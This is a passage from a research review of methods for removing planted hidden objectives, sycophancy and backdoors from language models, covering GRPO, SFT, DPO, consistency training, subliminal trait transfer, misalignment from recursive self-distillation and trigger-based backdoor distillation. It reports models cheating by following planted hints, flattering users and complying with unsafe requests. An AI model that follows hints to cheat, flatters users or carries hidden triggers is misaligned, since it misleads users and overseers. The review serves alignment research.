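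Some of the other runs seem to have depended on chance. On Llama with grading code, GRPO reduced cheating by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds and did not reduce it with a third. Before the repair, neither the model that GRPO later repaired by 82 points nor the one it failed to repair had given an honest answer in 30 groups of eight samples at normal temperature. But a model that answers honestly once in every few hundred samples could still give 240 dishonest answers in a row. If training happens to sample an honest answer early, it makes honest answers more common in later groups. On questions with metadata tags, GRPO at a temperature of 1.5 removed all the cheating with groups of eight and none with groups of sixteen. The report suggests that the additional samples diluted the signal. Luck is at least as plausible an explanation, because a larger group is more likely to include an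 honest answer.

### How much the SFT result proves

SFT had a large advantage in this comparison, as the report acknowledges. The researchers knew exactly what they had planted, and they removed it using the same kind of questions and the same hints. A developer who didn't know where a bad behavior came from couldn't build such a dataset.

Another problem with the 20B results is that the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints on 88.5 to 98.0 percent of questions, so the planting added at most 10.5 points. The starting rate depends heavily on the test: He and colleagues measured only 26.1 percent in the same original model with harder questions and a stricter definition. But the high starting rate also makes the 20B experiment an accidental test on a habit the model mostly had already, and SFT on outside answers reduced hint-following to about 10 percent.

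The report also claims that SFT erased the objective. In a control experiment, the SFT-repaired models cheated on 26 to 34 percent of questions, compared with 33 to 44 percent for models with no planted objective. This shows only that cheating returned to a normal rate. The researchers never retrained the repaired models on the original cheating data, which would have been a harder test. How much SFT suppressed the cheating is also uncertain, because in the reactivation experiments the SFT-repaired models still cheated on 47 percent of held-out questions on average, with wide variation.

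To test whether the habit would return, the researchers trained the models further on harmless multiple-choice questions. When this training used SFT, the average cheating rate ended between 33 and 36 percent regardless of the method tried first, even for the DPO models, which had still been cheating 89 percent of the time. Any SFT on similar questions evidently weakened the planted habit, which makes targeted SFT's success less impressive. A further round of DPO instead raised cheating by 3 to 7 points on average. It also reversed DPO's one success, on the 20B model with metadata tags. The first round had cut that model's cheating from 99 to 31 percent, but the further round raised it to 90.5 percent, close to the original model's 88.5 percent, so the first round had only suppressed the habit.

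### Why GRPO worked in one study and failed in the other

GRPO reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3 to 6.6 percent in He and colleagues' study, but had almost no effect on the same model in the hidden-objectives report. The difference is probably due to how varied the samples were. If each answer has a 70 percent chance of cheating, about three quarters of groups of four contain both cheating and other answers for GRPO to compare, but none do if the model always cheats. He and colleagues make the same point in their draft about the backdoor, which appeared in 100 percent of the initial samples. They therefore began with a round of SFT to make the samples varied enough for reinforcement learning.

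This explanation is an inference, since neither study varied how firmly it planted the behaviour while holding everything else fixed. The studies differed in other ways that could matter. For example, the hidden-objectives report mentions a KL penalty that kept its models near their starting point, while He and colleagues used none.

The average rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to predict whether GRPO will work. In He and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3-4B model cheated 71.9 percent of the time, about as often as the 20B model, and GRPO still collapsed. They measured the rate with one answer per question, so the model may have cheated every time on some questions and never on others. In that case, most groups would contain only cheating answers or only non-cheating ones. The success of the SFT warm-up fits this explanation.

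However, a lack of contrast would leave a model unchanged, and this one became much worse at questions without hints. The scoring may explain this. GRPO gave −1 to the hinted option and −0.2 to any other wrong option, then rescaled the scores within each group. In a group with three hinted answers and one random wrong answer, the random answer is reinforced exactly as strongly as a correct answer would have been. Training could therefore have taught the model to guess. PEARL discarded such wrong answers, so part of its advantage over GRPO on this model may come from the scoring rather than from practice at recovery.

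Before choosing a method, a developer can check for this problem by sampling several answers to each prompt and counting the prompts that produce both good and bad answers. If very few do, ordinary GRPO probably needs a round of SFT first.

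## Experiments on sycophancy

In the comparisons so far, researchers deliberately trained the misbehaviour into the model. Sycophancy develops without anyone intending it, so experiments on it avoid the objection that deliberately trained habits are shallow. Several of these experiments also train a model on its own answers, which makes them closer to the method in question.

### Where sycophancy comes from

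Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference tuning. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so training on their preferences should make a model more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this explanation but describes the earlier evidence for it as mostly observational.

Newer evidence suggests that preference tuning plays a smaller role in sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured three open model families after each stage of training and found that, on average, they were about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four were for OLMo 3 7B, with rises of 2 to 4 points. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference tuning with DPO can pass on unwanted habits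 from teacher models.

The three kinds of sycophancy also developed differently. The table gives the range across the three families.

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

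SFT made the models 27 to 35 points more flattering in advice, while making them somewhat better at standing by correct answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that different sycophantic behaviours have different origins. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one.

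That last finding conflicts with the first row of the table, where base models gave in most. The tests differ, however, because the objections in *Don't Blame The Preferences* escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. Either way, a developer who wants to remove sycophancy probably has to deal with several habits that came from different parts of training.

### Consistency training

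Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would answer the same prompt without the opinion. In the bias-augmented version, which James Chua and colleagues devised in 2024, the developer stores the model's answers to the neutral prompts, then uses them as SFT targets for the same prompts with the opinion added.

The training text is the model's own and nobody edits it. It still changes the model, because the model wrote it for a different prompt. Write x for the neutral prompt and x̃ for the prompt with the opinion. The average push is then

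average of ∇ log π(y | x̃) over answers y to x = −∇ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x̃) )

where the stored answers, and so the first distribution in the divergence, stay fixed. The push fades as the model's answers to the two prompts become alike. Nothing in this objective refers to the truth. If the model also flatters or errs on the neutral prompt, training copies the fault, which may be why consistency methods often strengthened planted sycophancy in the experiments described earlier.

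Irpan and colleagues tested the method on four of Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on questions from three collections, adding statements such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and tested on MMLU. The user always favoured a wrong option. The table shows how often each model avoided that option.

| Model | No training | SFT on own neutral answers | DPO on own answers | SFT on GPT-3.5's answers |
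|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes choose the suggested option by mistake. Gemma 2 2B answers 61 percent of the neutral questions correctly, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it can avoid the suggested one at most 87 percent of the time. As a separate check, Irpan and colleagues overwrote the model's activations on the prompt containing the user's opinion with those from the neutral prompt, and the model then avoided the suggested option 86 percent of the time.

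By the same calculation, consistency training closed only 30 to 45 percent of the gap between each untrained model and a model that ignores the user's opinion. More than half of the opinion's influence remained on the kind of prompt used in training, so no tests in other contexts are needed to show that training did not remove the sycophancy.

Another method trained the activations directly, so that the model's internal state after reading the opinion matched its state when the opinion was absent. This reduced sycophancy in the Gemma models about as much as SFT on the model's own answers did, but it hardly helped Gemini.

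SFT on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered Gemini's accuracy on neutral questions from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, while SFT on Gemini's own answers left it at 89.1 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also a much weaker model, so the larger drop could come from training on unfamiliar text, on worse text, or both.

### Pairing two of the model's own answers

The DPO column is the closest of these results to training on lightly edited outputs. The model wrote both answers in each pair, the better one in response to the neutral prompt and the worse one in response to the prompt with the opinion. But it wrote them separately, so their wording can differ throughout, whereas a light edit would change only the faulty part.

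This method gave the best result on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini, which became almost twice as likely to choose the user's wrong option. The harm must have come from contrasting the better answers with the worse ones, because SFT on answers like the better ones made Gemini less sycophantic.

Gemini already avoided the suggested option 86 percent of the time, so in most pairs both answers were probably good. Razin and colleagues used the same kind of data in their refusal experiment, in which DPO on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse less. For a separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. They don't describe a similar filter for sycophancy. A developer using this method should probably discard every pair in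 which the opinion didn't change the answer.

### On-policy consistency training

In ordinary consistency training, the stored answers stay the same while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches the model surface features of the stored text. In their version, the current model answers the prompt with the opinion, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores every token of that answer. The frozen copy reads the neutral prompt instead. The score for token t is

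δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | earlier tokens, x)

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the frozen copy. Suppose the model writes "Water boils at a higher". The word "higher" is likely after the user's mistaken claim and unlikely without it, so its δ is large, and training makes the word less likely. The sum of δ over an answer, averaged over the model's own samples, is the reverse KL divergence, which is the divergence in the earlier formula with the two distributions swapped.

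The swap changes how strongly training pushes against an entrenched habit. In the one-parameter model, p is the probability of flattering when the user gives an opinion, and q is the probability when the user doesn't. SFT on stored answers lowers the log-odds of flattery in proportion to p − q. On-policy training lowers them in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference between the log-odds of p and q.

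| Flattery with the opinion | Flattery without it | Push from SFT | Push from on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On-policy training is slightly more effective against a mild habit but far less effective against one the model shows almost every time, because the model then almost never samples the alternative. A more severe form of this problem stopped GRPO from working on the most firmly implanted cheating.

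Han and colleagues trained three models that were only mildly sycophantic. They used 14,222 pairs of prompts built from MMLU questions for training and 6,000 pairs built from other questions for testing. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the wrong option the user had suggested.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 18.8% | 10.9% | 15.4% |
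| SFT on stored answers | 12.9% | 12.0% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| On-policy | 8.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 8.1% |

These figures understate the improvement because they include ordinary mistakes. Without an opinion in the prompt, the models chose the same wrong option about 5.7 percent of the time. The opinion therefore added 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after SFT and 2.4 after on-policy training. On-policy training removed about three quarters of the opinion's effect, while SFT removed a little over 40 percent, close to the reduction from SFT in Irpan and colleagues' experiment.

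In every training prompt that included an opinion, the user was wrong, so a model could have done well by learning to reject whatever the user proposed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of what happens inside sycophantic models, included both correct and incorrect user opinions in its DPO data to prevent this.

 

Han and colleagues' models show no sign of such contrariness. They still chose an option slightly more often when the user suggested it than when the user gave no opinion, whereas a contrarian model would choose it less often.

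The table doesn't compare the two methods cleanly, because their training settings also differed. On-policy training used smaller batches, so it made about four times as many weight updates from the same prompts. The paper also gives two different learning rates for it, one that is half the SFT rate and one that is five times the SFT rate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* included a placebo model, trained for the same number of updates on pairs with no coherent preference, and a similar control would help here.

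SFT on stored answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of where they started. Both methods used the model's own text, so training on its own text doesn't protect a model from damage. On-policy training also did damage when Han and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, lowering Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 80.8 to 59.2 percent.

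The test questions were new, and the opinions came from 60 templates, including "My intuition is telling me it's X" and "According to a leading expert, the answer is X", so the models had evidently learned more than particular phrases. But the format was the same as in training, with one suggestion attached to one multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, the researchers trained an attacking model to find prompts that broke each defence, but they ran no such search for sycophancy. The results show that the models learned to discount a suggestion in the question, which is the behaviour that Yao and colleagues traced to pretraining. The researchers didn't test whether the models gave in when a user objected to an answer, so the results don't show any effect on the habit of backing down in conversation.

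### Justified changes of mind

A model that never changed its answer would pass most tests of sycophancy, but it would also fail to correct real mistakes that users pointed out. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured justified and unjustified changes of answer separately.

Four open models answered factual questions and then received a second message. If the first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the message contained a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own view. Before any training, the models gave up 17 percent (Qwen3-8B) to 74 percent (Llama-3.2-3B) of their correct answers when challenged. When the note was presented as a reference, they corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers.

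Ma and colleagues built DPO pairs from each model's own behaviour before training. One set taught the model to keep a correct answer under pressure, and another taught it to accept evidence. They trained each model on each set separately and on both together, then tested it on new questions from four datasets, giving 16 model-dataset combinations.

Training against pressure made models give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them worse at accepting evidence. The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where the model gave in 32.9 points less often but also corrected itself from a reference note 53.7 points less often. On algebra problems, the same model corrected itself 18.3 points less often when the evidence came as a reference, and 53.2 points less often when the user offered the same evidence as an opinion. On these problems, it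 seems to have learned to discount the user even when the user had a good reason.

Joint training improved resistance to pressure and both kinds of correction in 9 of the 16 combinations, but made at least one of the three worse in the other 7. For Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking dataset, it kept most of the gain in resistance. Giving in to pressure fell by 26.4 points, and correction rose slightly instead of falling sharply. SFT on the better answers alone produced similar trade-offs.

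After DPO training against pressure, Qwen3-8B, the model that had resisted pressure best, gave in more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. SFT on the better answers alone made it give in less often on three of the four. Irpan and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini, which had little sycophancy to begin with. Training on the better answers alone helped, but adding the worse ones did harm.

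The number of pairs closely matches the number of questions on which each model had already kept its correct answer under pressure, 336 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 1,000 for Qwen3-8B. The better answers were therefore probably ones the model had produced without help. If so, Qwen3-8B was already unlikely to give the worse answers, and much of DPO's effect was to make them even less likely, which can shift probability to unintended answers. The Llama models would also have learned to resist pressure on new questions from examples in which they had already resisted it, so the correction did spread beyond the cases in the data.

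Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a shared mechanism. They ranked each model's neurons by how much they contributed to giving in and to accepting evidence, and 38 to 90 percent of the top 50 appeared on both lists. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because both rankings compared a conversation that had a second message with one that had none, so neurons that respond to any follow-up message could appear on both lists.

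The behavioural result holds without that explanation. A model may give in less often because it has become less sycophantic or because it has become more stubborn, and a test that applies only unjustified pressure can't distinguish the two.

### Advice about other people

Personal advice has no answer key, and the flattery takes the form of siding with the user. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tried to reduce it with judgments from the model itself. In their main experiments, Qwen3-8B learned from prompts about conflicts between people:

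1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's behaviour affects, such as a partner or a colleague, and selects three.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some respond directly to the user, and others take the viewpoint of someone else in the story.
3. The frozen copy judges whether each of these people, and the user, could accept each answer.
4. Answers that everyone accepts become the better halves of preference pairs, and answers that someone vetoes become the worse halves.

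The procedure repeats with fresh answers, for three rounds in all. As in consistency training, the developer gets a less sycophantic answer by changing the prompt, then trains the model to prefer such answers when given the original prompt. The loss is DPO with an added term that raises the probability of the better answer. This term proved essential. On questions where people endorsed the user in 52.7 percent of their clear verdicts, the model endorsed the user in 80.2 percent after training with plain DPO and in 57.3 percent with the added term.

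The method reduced sycophancy on all four test sets. Across four model families, the average gap between the models' and people's endorsement rates on general advice fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Endorsement of users who said they intended to do harm fell from 34.4 to 3.4 percent. When two people in a conflict each told their side, the model cleared both 26.6 percent of the time, down from 62.9 percent.

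The endorsement rate counts only answers that explicitly take a side. On general advice, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 82.6 to 48.9 percent after training, but the share of answers that took a side rose from 11.5 to 28.2 percent. As a share of all answers, explicit endorsement rose from about 9.5 to 14 percent and explicit criticism rose from 2 to 14 percent, so the model learned to criticise more, but not to endorse less. On statements of harmful intent, endorsement fell from about 8 to 2 percent of all answers and criticism rose from about 7 to 83 percent.

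Two of the alternatives the researchers tried show how easily training can miss the disposition. In one, they used DPO to make Qwen3-8B prefer neutral answers. The model almost stopped taking sides, but it still accepted the user's account and validated the user's feelings, which a developer who measured only explicit endorsement would have missed. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating.

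In the other, they sampled ten of the model's own answers to each prompt and preferred those whose stance matched a human's. By the third pass through the data, the model ranked every training pair correctly and the loss was close to zero. But on new advice questions its endorsement rate was 89.4 percent, no better than before training. It had fitted the pairs without learning when to disagree. The same method worked on statements of harmful intent, where the right stance was always to criticise. Evidently, a fixed response is much easier to learn than how to judge who is in the right.

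The main method also shows signs of surface learning. Before a further round of training to correct the problem, the model spoke as a character in the user's story in 26.7 percent of its answers to statements of harmful intent, for instance describing how the user had hurt its feelings. It had copied the voice of some of the training answers along with their stance. Training also did not stop at the human rate of endorsement on its own, and the researchers had tuned the settings to land near that rate. Endorsement on advice questions was 83 percent after the first round, 70 percent after the second and 45 percent after the third.

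Training on the model's own text may not have been essential. The pairs built for Qwen3-8B also reduced sycophancy in Qwen3-32B, which did not generate the text, but the two models belong to the same family.

### Testing transfer from facts to advice

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each test set, so their results don't show whether a correction carries over even from one kind of advice to another. None of these studies trained a model on its own answers to factual questions and then measured how it gives personal advice.

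Two papers give reasons to expect little transfer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) could strengthen or weaken agreement and praise independently by changing a model's activations. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that three proposed modes of sycophancy were almost indistinguishable in the model's text but perfectly separable in its activations.

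*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a more direct hint. It reduced sycophancy by pruning, which deletes selected parts of the network, and then tested the pruned models on social sycophancy. Social sycophancy scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.6 points from starting values above 90 percent. But telling the models not to be sycophantic didn't change the scores much either, so scores on this test may be hard to change. Pruning also differs from training on a model's own text.

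A proper transfer test would apply consistency training on multiple-choice questions, then test the model on tasks progressively less like them. The first could be the pasta question, which has a correct answer but no options to choose from. The next tests would cover objections to a correct answer, then matters of opinion, and finally personal advice. For matters of opinion, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) suggests measuring whether the model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view. A placebo model, trained for the same number of steps on text unrelated to sycophancy, would show how much of any change came from training in general.

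If the model improved only on multiple-choice questions, it would have learned to handle one kind of cue. If it improved on every factual question but not on advice, training might have changed a real disposition to defer on facts, while flattery in advice came from a separate disposition. But training could also have partly suppressed a single disposition behind both behaviours. Behavioural tests alone couldn't distinguish these two explanations.

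Improvement that extended as far as personal advice would be much better evidence that training had changed something general, provided the model still agreed with users who were right. The test would therefore need to include users with good evidence and users who had behaved well. On one set of conflicts, for example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' model sided less often with users in the wrong but also condemned more users who had done nothing wrong.

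## Hidden traits in self-generated text

An editor who corrects a flattering answer changes the visible signs of flattery, such as a compliment or a false claim, and leaves most of the other words as the model wrote them. Experiments since 2025 have shown that ordinary-looking text can carry traits of the model that wrote it, so a disposition may still influence training after its visible signs are deleted.

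### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

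Number sequences also transmitted harmful traits. A student trained on sequences from a teacher fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned became misaligned itself, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The original study also contains a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training gives the teacher its trait by changing the shared starting weights by a small amount d.
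2. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by approximately Jd, where J is the table of derivatives showing how each output depends on each weight.
3. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, that step is ηJᵀJd.
4. The product of this step with d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

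d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The product is positive whenever the teacher's outputs on that input have changed, whatever the input is about, so the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. Training on text sampled from the teacher has a similar effect on average, with more noise. If the models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument no longer holds.

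*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. They trained a teacher on the digits and a student only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet the student recognised 55 percent of digits. When they removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to chance, 10 percent.

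Traits transfer much more strongly when teacher and student start from the same base model, but they can transfer without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small language models on number sequences. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 percent of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and their median gain was 35 points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and the order of pretraining data, only 19 percent of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

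### A model and its own later version

A model that trains on its own earlier answers meets the shared-start condition, because the teacher is the same model at the time it wrote them. At first the two are identical, so the expected gradient on the model's own samples is zero. Once the corrections change the weights, the student differs slightly from the model that wrote the stored text. Training on the unedited words then pulls the student back towards that earlier model, including any disposition that affects how it writes on those prompts. This may partly explain why Qwen's own ordinary answers revived harmful choices in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. Sampling new answers after each update would avoid the pull.

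The theorem applies more directly when a developer trains an earlier version of a model on a later version's edited answers. Bai and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on answers their assistant had revised. If an assistant picks up a bad disposition after pretraining, its revised answers could pass some of it on to the new model.

Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different points in one model's pretraining. Preferences passed between many of the pairs, including some whose two versions were not close together. Transfer was strongest when both came from late in pretraining.

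### Rewriting and filtering

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when the meaning of the text is fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness. They trained one student on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The first student chose dolphins 19 points more often than the second. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

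The trait transferred even when the text contradicted it. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. The experiment did not test sycophancy, but by analogy, if a sycophantic model revised an answer so that it correctly contradicted the user, the new wording might still carry some of the model's tendency to agree.

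*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues, by contrast, that small changes such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroy the signal. The evidence on paraphrasing conflicts less than it seems to, because the experiments differed. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the biased model wrote the paraphrases itself. They say the earlier result came from a test in which researchers reworded the student's prompts, which reduced the transfer.

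The evidence is mixed on whether hidden traits depend on word order to transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the trait transfer in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. A light edit changes the text far less, so most of the signal would probably survive it.

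Some tokens may carry much more of a hidden trait's signal than others. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) cites a finding that the signal is in the tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions, and that leaving those tokens out of training stops the trait from transferring. An edit that happened to change them would remove more of the signal than its length suggests, but an editor looking for flattery has no way to recognise them.

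Nief and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. One student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the original system prompt and in 13 percent with no system prompt.

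Not every trait transfers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's preference acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. For four of the 16 animals they tested in one Qwen model, adding the vector did not change the model's preference, and those preferences did not transfer. On this account, a broad tendency to agree could plausibly transfer, but a backdoor that has no effect without its trigger is unlikely to.

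Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied misalignment, a trait closer to what developers worry about. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers in one narrow area, then had these teachers answer harmless prompts. Another model filtered out answers that were still misaligned. Students trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers to 57.6 percent of test prompts, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model and 83.3 percent for the teachers.

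When the training prompts were mathematics problems, the students' rate was only 25.6 percent, despite about six times as many examples. One reason may be that general answers can more easily contain slightly bad advice that a filter misses than solutions to mathematics problems can. Edited answers about everyday topics are more like the general answers than the mathematics solutions.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

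The August 2026 study *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examined how preference training raised OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12 to 32 percent. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same texts, so the difference came from which model the student learned to imitate and which it learned to avoid.

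The pairs looked neutral. Only 11 conversations in the whole dataset included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the assistant giving in to a false one. The better answers agreed with the user 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for the worse ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it.

The DPO loss suggests an explanation. If one model C writes all the better answers and another model R all the worse ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

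r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Training therefore makes the student more like C and less like R in every way that affects their writing, and some of those changes carry over to situations outside the data. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the better answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

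These data were off-model, and the student and the Qwen teachers had different starting points, so the theorem about shared weights doesn't explain the result. But the finding suggests an advantage for lightly edited pairs. Most words are the same on both sides and come from the same model, so any trait they carry should largely cancel out. SFT trains only on the edited answers, so it doesn't have this cancellation.

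The more heavily an output is edited, the more the pair contrasts the editor with the model. In the CLAIR experiment, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were heavy enough that its own habits could easily have entered the text. A stronger editor isn't necessarily safer, because the larger models in the sycophancy study were often more sycophantic.

### Misalignment from repeated self-distillation

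In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang started with ordinary safety-trained models. They chose 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B always refused or answered safely. They then used self-distillation, training a student copy to match a teacher copy that saw the same request with a harmless remark added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The updated model then became both teacher and student for the next step.

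When the teacher copy wrote the training text and the remark was "Excellent", compliance with 440 other unsafe requests rose from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4. When the student copy wrote the text, compliance reached 47 to 57 percent. These figures are close to the worst case because the researchers reported the most misaligned stage of training at which the model still wrote sensible answers.

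The zero-gradient result doesn't apply here because the remark makes the teacher's probabilities slightly different from the student's. Each update starts from a model that has already shifted, so small shifts can add up. The researchers found the largest changes in the first few tokens of the answers, where safety training tends to have most of its effect. One reading is that safety training had only suppressed the models' willingness to comply, and that repeated small shifts restored it.

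Training a model on its own output did not automatically increase its compliance with unsafe requests. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no effect on compliance, and a remark telling the model not to help did not increase it. Harmless prompts raised compliance, to between 53 and 83 percent, only when the researchers selected those whose training updates most favoured unsafe answers.

In Han and colleagues' on-policy consistency training, the teacher can't drift because it is a frozen copy of the starting model. A developer who repeatedly samples, edits and retrains has no such fixed teacher. No one has tested whether harm can build up from light edits in the same way, but it would be sensible to check the model's refusals after every round.

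### Backdoors in text and in probabilities

A student model can learn from a teacher's text or from its full output probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the probabilities also convey the teacher's preferences among the words it did not write. This makes a large difference for backdoors.

In another study from October 2026, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*) trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a trigger. They then trained clean student models on the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests when the trigger was the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused 99 to 100 percent of these requests.

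| Student | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on text refused an average of 1.7 percent of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2 percent before training. This average covers four triggers and two kinds of training text, number sequences and ordinary answers. Most of the figures come from single runs, but the gap between students trained on text and those trained on probabilities is large and consistent enough that it is probably not due to chance.

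Mansurov and colleagues found that text can carry a trait broader than a backdoor. They trained a teacher model on science exam questions, then trained Qwen3-0.6B on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Qwen3-0.6B's score on new exam questions rose from 50.0 to 57.3 percent. When the text came from a teacher without exam training, the score was 49.2 percent. Exam training probably affects how a model writes in many situations, whereas a backdoored teacher writes normally until the trigger appears.

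The experiment shows that clean text rarely installs a backdoor. It didn't test whether training on such text removes an existing one, because all the students started without a backdoor. The result fits the earlier finding that training on 320 of a backdoored model's own answers restored its mathematical ability but little of the backdoor.

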